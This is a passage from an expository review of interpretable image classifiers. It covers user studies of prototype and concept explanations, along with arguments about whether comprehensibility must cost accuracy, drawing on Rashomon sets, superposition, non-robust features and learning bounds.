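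The BagNet results show that a faithful explanation can still be hard to use. BagNet always predicts the class whose map contains the most evidence, so participants only had to find the map with the most red and least blue. They identified the prediction 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes apparently looked too similar to compare by eye.

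ProtoTree had 511 decision points, with up to ten on the path to an answer. This overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions. They still did little better than guessing. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so their difficulty was probably in judging whether a picture contained a prototype. People's ratings of how similar the prototypes were to parts of the picture had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own scores, and the researchers found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism that such networks can match patches that people don't find alike.

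*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people's numerical ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. It also objects that HIVE hid the networks' similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations deliberately because their pilot tests had suggested leaving out most technical details. A bird expert with the full explanation and more time might do better than these participants, most of whom were unfamiliar with machine learning.

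Participants nevertheless valued explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. Many readable models, such as CHiQPM, lose less accuracy than that. But the question was hypothetical, and the participants had just found the explanations hard to use.

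Some newer experiments have tested narrower skills. *EPIC* (2025) and *ProDG* (2026) add prototypes to networks that are already trained. People did better than chance at recognising correct predictions with EPIC, and at telling which prototypes belonged to an ImageNet class with ProDG. Recognising correct predictions doesn't by itself show that people can spot wrong ones, since HIVE's participants recognised correct predictions but also accepted most of the wrong ones.

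*Tell me why* (2025) describes a classifier that is interpretable by design and reports a user study of whether each prototype consistently represented one thing. For each prototype, the study used 50 randomly chosen pictures in which that prototype had affected the prediction. One prototype matched a bird's breast in every case, and another matched people in 82% of cases. A third responded to text in the picture, such as a photographer's signature, which might be a bias in the data. Consistent prototypes are easier to name, but the study did not test whether people could use them to catch mistakes. *Tell me why* notes that evaluating the classifier for clinical use would require a more complex study, with protocols like HIVE's.

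### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, varied the number of parts directly. They explained a scene classifier's decisions as weighted sums of named concepts, the same form a concept bottleneck model uses. Participants looked at a picture and ticked the concepts they could see in it. The software added up the weights and showed the resulting scores for four classes. A separate group saw ten example pictures for each class instead. The study had 125 participants.

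| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the class with the highest score was the one the model had predicted. The researchers used only pictures for which the correct ticks would have given the right answer, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Software did the arithmetic, but people still scored only about 64% because they missed concepts or saw ones that weren't there. They spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept when there were 32, compared with 2.2 seconds when there were eight.

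In a second part of the study, participants chose how many concepts they would like an explanation to use, after seeing how much of the model's behaviour explanations of each size could account for. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33%), followed by eight (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32 concepts.

The evidence that people prefer that limit is stronger than the evidence that they can't handle more concepts. No participant did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, and people identified the model's prediction about equally well with 8, 16 or 32. The clearest effect of adding concepts was that people recognised a smaller share of them, with most of the drop between 8 and 16.

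The numbers also refer to all the concepts a person has to look for, not the concepts per class. A QPM uses five features for each class, so comparing four classes could involve up to 20 different features. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts, well beyond the range that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. HIVE's pilot tests similarly suggest that 511 decision points are too many, but neither study establishes a number below which a model becomes easy to understand.

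Concepts can also be harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple predictors on the features of an ordinary network and found that most concepts were harder to predict than most classes. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to predict than "bathroom" itself. In such cases, it is doubtful that the network works out the class from the concepts.

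### A clear model and its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested people's understanding of a whole model. The model predicted apartment prices instead of classifying images, so its inputs already had plain meanings. It was a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Participants saw either this two-input version or one with eight inputs, with the weights either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

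In the first of four experiments, 1,250 participants guessed what price a model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who could see all eight weights of the larger model were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. The extra numbers apparently confused people more than they helped, even though a weighted sum of eight numbers can be worked out on paper and so should count as simulatable in Lipton's sense.

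Understanding the two-input model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people followed an eight-input model with hidden weights. They would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the predictions.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price, which was far too much. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average.

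Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who are focused on the weights may not notice that the apartment is unusual. They may also anchor on the model's price because they have just worked it out. People who couldn't see the weights tended to assume that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed a lower price and stayed closer to that guess.

Two further experiments tested whether anchoring or information overload explained the results. In one, 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all the apartments before learning about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the other, 800 participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Seeing the weights still made them worse at correcting mistakes, but made no significant difference when a message warned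 them that the apartment was unusual. Information overload is therefore the more likely explanation, although anchoring may have contributed in the earlier experiments. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimates first, and hiding the weights until someone wants to see them.

People can therefore understand every part of a model and still miss its mistakes. They could easily understand what a bathroom is and how much the model added for one. But the model did not account for how many bathrooms are reasonable for one bedroom, and a person reading one weight at a time has no particular reason to notice that omission. With an image classifier, people must also recognise the parts, and their errors about several parts can compound as the flower detector's did.

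The weights were much more useful to the researchers, who saw that the model weighted bathrooms very heavily and used this to design an apartment that it would get wrong. Gao and colleagues similarly used their bracket-counting circuit to predict which lists their model would get wrong. In both cases, specialists were looking for weaknesses and had time to study the model, unlike the participants, who had to judge one case after another.

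## Whether comprehensibility must cost accuracy: the arguments

Most of the readable classifiers lost some accuracy, but that doesn't show that they had to. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises only if none of the accurate models is interpretable. The size of the trade-off is then the accuracy that people must give up to get an interpretable model. A single readable model that matched the best opaque one would therefore show that there is no trade-off for its task. Failed attempts show only that nobody has found such a model yet, so people on both sides have had to argue from general principles.

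### Many good models, probably including a simple one

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily costs accuracy. She argues in three steps:

1. A finite collection of data can't single out one best model, so many models may fit it almost equally well.
2. If these models are numerous and differ in their predictions, simpler models can probably approximate some of them.
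3. Some of the simpler models are then both accurate and interpretable.

The argument does not assume that nature is simple, which Rudin declines to claim.

The set of nearly best models is called the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

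where F is a class of models, L is the error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error and θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 11% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F, or the share of models in the class that are good.

To show why the ratio matters, Semenova and colleagues imagine drawing a small class of models at random from a class of 100,000. If 1% of the 100,000 are good, 526 draws are almost certain to include a good one, because the chance of missing every time is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% are good, it takes about 5,000 draws.

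They admit that the example is artificial, since nobody picks readable models at random. If one model in a million is readable and the Rashomon set contains a billion models, the set should include about a thousand readable ones, provided readability is unrelated to accuracy. If the two conflict, it may include none, and whether they conflict is the point in dispute. Another of their results assumes, instead of a random draw, that every complex model has a simple one close to it. That is plausible for some families of formulas, but it is hard to see how anyone would check it for image classifiers.

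There is good evidence that comprehensible models can be as accurate as opaque ones on tables of data. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and past offences were just as accurate on data from a county in Florida. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Reading the models revealed mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a comparison on fixed data does not measure.

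*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which the best opaque method led the main transparent one by less than 5% on average. A study of policy problems found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but also found that the interpretable models, despite their simple form, were not inherently easier to explain.

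### From tables to photographs

Rudin makes her claim most strongly for data whose columns already mean something, such as a person's number of past arrests. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images, where the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing. She also says that limiting a model to a few inputs, a common way to keep it readable, makes no sense for pixels.

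Semenova and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats. If very different kinds of algorithm perform about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large. Handwritten digits roughly meet this condition, since a random forest on raw pixels came within about three points of the best neural network. But photographs don't meet it, because the classifiers that counted small visual features before deep learning were far less accurate on ImageNet than VGG-16. Deep networks with very different designs reach similar accuracies, so there may be many good models for photographs, but the known ones are opaque.

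The argument works better once a backbone has turned the pixels into features, because the data then resemble a table. CHiQPM lost only 0.8 points on ImageNet with five features per class, as one would expect if many different final steps work almost equally well. But this required retraining the backbone, which stayed opaque. ProtoPNet, which Rudin offers as an example of interpretable computer vision, also has an opaque backbone.

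### Finding the simple model and understanding it

A simple, accurate model may exist without anyone being able to find it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give an example from logic. Take a rule with three clauses, such as this invented one for recognising animals:

(striped and four-legged) or (winged and beaked) or (scaly and finned)

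No fast algorithm can reliably learn rules of this kind from examples and return them in this form, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. A fast algorithm can learn them in a longer form, which takes one condition from each clause:

(striped or winged or scaly) and (striped or winged or finned) and …

This version has eight groups. With ten conditions per clause, it would have 1,000. The short rule is just as accurate as the long one, so the drawback of readability here is the time needed to find the short rule.

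This is a worst case, but a program from Rudin's group found the best possible list of rules for the Florida data in under a minute. Flint concludes in *Search versus design* that the real trade-off is between interpretability and ease of implementation. He expects the difficult work to be needed only once, because a good search algorithm can be reused. That may be true of rule lists, but weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense models, and the extra compute is needed again for every model.

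Flint also objects that simplicity is a weak proxy for what people can understand. People easily follow complicated social situations but need training to grasp some short definitions in abstract algebra. He would instead measure the length of a model's shortest description in concepts that a particular person already has, without counting the length of the concepts themselves. On this measure, "has whiskers" is short, even if a network needs thousands of weights to detect whiskers.

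Semenova and colleagues measure simplicity by the size or flexibility of a class of models, not by whether people understand its members. By that measure, a classifier that assigned five meaningless features to each class would be as simple as one that used beaks and wings. The accurate, simple model that their theorems guarantee could therefore be one that nobody understands.

### More features than units

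Superposition is a reason to expect comprehensibility to reduce accuracy. Photographs probably contain more useful features than a network has units. A readable network that gives each feature its own unit must omit some features, so it should be less accurate than an ordinary network of the same width.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer numbers h and then try to recover it:

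h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is again three directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2)

If b is zero, the network recovers the following values.

| Active features | Compressed form h | Readings before ReLU | Recovered values |
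|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings come from multiplying x by the table WᵀW, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix. Its off-diagonal entries, all −½ here, show how much each feature disturbs the others.

To compare sharing with dedicated units, suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a squared error of ½, and all three with probability p³, which gives an error of 3. The average error is therefore

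1.5p² + 1.5p³

A network with one unit dedicated to each of two features can only use a constant value for the third. The best constant is the third feature's average, p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active 5% of the time, the error is 0.004 when the features share units and 0.048 when the units are dedicated, about 12 times as much. The two errors are equal when p is one third, and most things in photographs are much rarer than that. A third unit would remove the error but make the network 50% wider.

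The extra width could be much greater in a large network, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Features can avoid overlapping only if they don't outnumber the units, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes for the same toy model.

Networks can also compute with features that share units. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 units to return the absolute values of 100 numbers. With dedicated units, this takes two per number, one for positive values and one for negative ones, or 200 in all. When the numbers were rarely nonzero, all 40 units became polysemantic, and the network still gave useful approximations. However, training weighted each number 20% less than the one before it, so most of the 100 hardly counted.

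Extra width can recover the lost accuracy if there are enough units for every feature that matters and training gives each feature its own unit. Otherwise, the network may use the new units to hold even more features that share units. In the toy models, penalizing the units' activity removed superposition but increased the error. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the amount of superposition in toy models also depends on weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks the weights.

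Elhage and colleagues point out that compute limits networks more than the number of units does. If inactive units used no compute, splitting a polysemantic unit into several dedicated ones would take no more compute, because only the units for the features present would run. A mixture of experts partly achieves this by running units in fixed blocks. If only one kth of its units run for each input, it can have k times as many units for about the same compute. On this view, superposition means that readable networks need more compute, but it does not limit their accuracy.

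An ImageNet classifier may also need fewer dedicated units than a language model. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people mentioned less than once in a million tokens. A feature that rare would appear in about one of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, so it could hardly affect accuracy. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks, and nobody has counted the features an ImageNet classifier needs.

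### Patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, visible or not. A classifier that relied only on visible features would give up this evidence.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

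average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ. It is robust if it stays useful after someone has changed every picture slightly in the most harmful way:

average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ

where δ is the change and γ is positive. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. For example, suppose y·f(x) averages 0.2, but an invisible change can lower it by 0.5. The feature then helps on ordinary pictures and points to the wrong class on altered ones.

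To test whether such features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. They took a training picture, for example of a dog, and chose a target class at random, for example "cat".
2. They changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat.
3. They saved the altered picture with the label "cat".
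4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network reached good accuracy, although a person would have learned almost nothing about cats or dogs from the training set, because the labels were random and unrelated to what the pictures visibly showed. The network must have learned mainly from the tiny changes, which could help on the test only if similar patterns occur in ordinary photographs.

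In another version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would have learned the wrong answers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks could still learn the non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set of mostly robust features. They started with a network trained to resist small changes. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until this network's last layer of features responded the same way to both. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures gave a network that was fairly accurate and also resisted small changes. When they repeated the procedure starting with an ordinary network, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no resistance to small changes.

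"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that a network's explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless its training changes. Methods that make explanations clearer after training may hide patterns that the network uses. This supports making models interpretable by design, even if that makes them less accurate.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reply that the invisible patterns are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of two image collections, both with labels and with three label-free methods. They then measured a simple classifier's accuracy on the resulting features, as a share of its accuracy on features from networks trained on natural pictures.

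| Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs | Training with labels | Training to remove noise from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Non-robust features | 64.5% | 14.1% |

The non-robust features were much less useful without labels. But image classifiers are usually trained with labels and tested on similar pictures, where the shortcuts help. The reply therefore doesn't remove the accuracy gap, though it suggests that some of the lost accuracy would help little elsewhere. A readable model that had lost only shortcuts should close part of the gap on pictures from new sources. The bird models of Koh and colleagues even beat the ordinary network when the backgrounds changed, although people could see those backgrounds.

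Invisible patterns may also be easy to describe. The compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment were barely visible, but anyone can understand "this picture was heavily compressed". A readable model could use such a pattern openly if someone identified it. Some altered pictures exploit the faults of one particular network rather than useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs". Correcting such faults need not reduce accuracy.

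Training networks to resist small changes to images has made them much less accurate. In 2021, Wong and colleagues lost about 13 points on ImageNet this way, and Hoffmann and colleagues lost about 20 on birds. These losses are a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model must give up to be readable, because a readable model doesn't have to withstand the worst possible change to every pixel.

### Choosing from fewer models

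Dziugaite and colleagues avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can sort the models in a class into readable and unreadable ones, and they ask what happens when training may choose only from the readable ones. The error of the chosen model has two parts:

error = lowest error in the class + extra error from choosing with limited data

Restricting the class to readable models can never reduce the lowest error that any available model can achieve, because the larger class already included every readable model. It can reduce the extra error that comes from choosing a model using limited training data, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the training examples by luck.

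A common estimate of the second part is √(C/m), where C measures how flexible the class is and m is the number of training examples. This formula is only a rough upper limit. As an invented example, suppose the best model overall has an error of 10% and the best readable model has an error of 12%, and that C is 100 for the full class and 4 for the readable class.

| Training examples | All models | Readable models only |
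|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% + 10% = 20% | 12% + 2% = 14% |
| 160,000 | 10% + 2.5% = 12.5% | 12% + 0.5% = 12.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% + 1% = 11% | 12% + 0.2% = 12.2% |

Using only models that people can understand improves accuracy when there is little training data. With a lot of data, it lowers accuracy unless one of those models can be as accurate as the best model of any kind. Some researchers can therefore correctly find a trade-off and others an improvement, depending on how much data they use.

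Even when data are scarce, the readable class can lose its advantage if the full class contains a model with almost no error. The second part can then shrink like C/m instead. With 10,000 examples, it would be 1% for the full class instead of 10%.

Some of the readable image models fit this pattern. The sequential concept model for knee X-rays needed only about a quarter of the data to match an ordinary network, and Kartezio did well with a few microscope images. ImageNet is much larger, so readable models should gain less from restriction there. However, ResNet-50 has about 20 times as many weights as ImageNet has training pictures and still works on new pictures, so its number of weights is a poor guide to C. Dziugaite and colleagues allow for a class that is very flexible in general but much less so on the data at hand. Restricting such a class would help little even with a small dataset.

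Their analysis also requires people to decide, without looking at the training data, which models are readable. So it doesn't cover methods such as Sparse CLIP, where people judge the features after training, if they judge them using the training pictures.

### A task without a short description

The most pessimistic argument is that whether something looks like a cat may depend on a huge number of conditions and exceptions. Any accurate classifier would then have to contain all that detail, and no person could take it in.

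The best evidence for this is that people have done badly at writing the conditions down. Flint observed in 2020 that nobody knew how to design a program that tells cats from dogs, although programmers can easily write one that sorts numbers. People recognise cats without being able to state a rule that covers every case. Segerie and Gédéon's graph of visible features kept growing in proportion to the number of images. Zhang found that the circuit for one ImageNet class had about 11,000 nodes. More accurate networks also tend to have less interpretable units.

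None of this rules out a shorter description. Mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so failing to find a shorter description is weak evidence that none exists. A trained network gives only an upper limit on the shortest description's length, because training doesn't look for the shortest one. That limit has already fallen a long way, as EfficientNet-B0 is much more accurate than AlexNet with less than a tenth of the weights.

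A long description can also be readable if it divides into parts, as Flint's example of the car shows. Length therefore only prevents one person from grasping the whole model. Its parts would be unreadable only if they depended on one another so heavily that nobody could describe any of them alone.

BagNets are evidence against such heavy dependence, at least for much of ImageNet, because they do well by adding up votes from separate patches. But the last few points of accuracy may need more complicated connections, and some of the difficulty may lie in the opaque network that turns each patch into a vote.

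Counting how many new parts a readable classifier needs for each added category could test the argument. If categories can share parts such as fur, wheels and leaves, the number should fall as the classifier grows. If it stays the same even after someone has merged the duplicates, the task probably has no compact description in terms of such parts. Segerie and Gédéon's growing graph was not yet a fair test, because they had not tried reorganising it. CHiQPM handles 1,000 categories with 50 features, which looks like extensive sharing, but if those features are polysemantic, each may represent many different parts.
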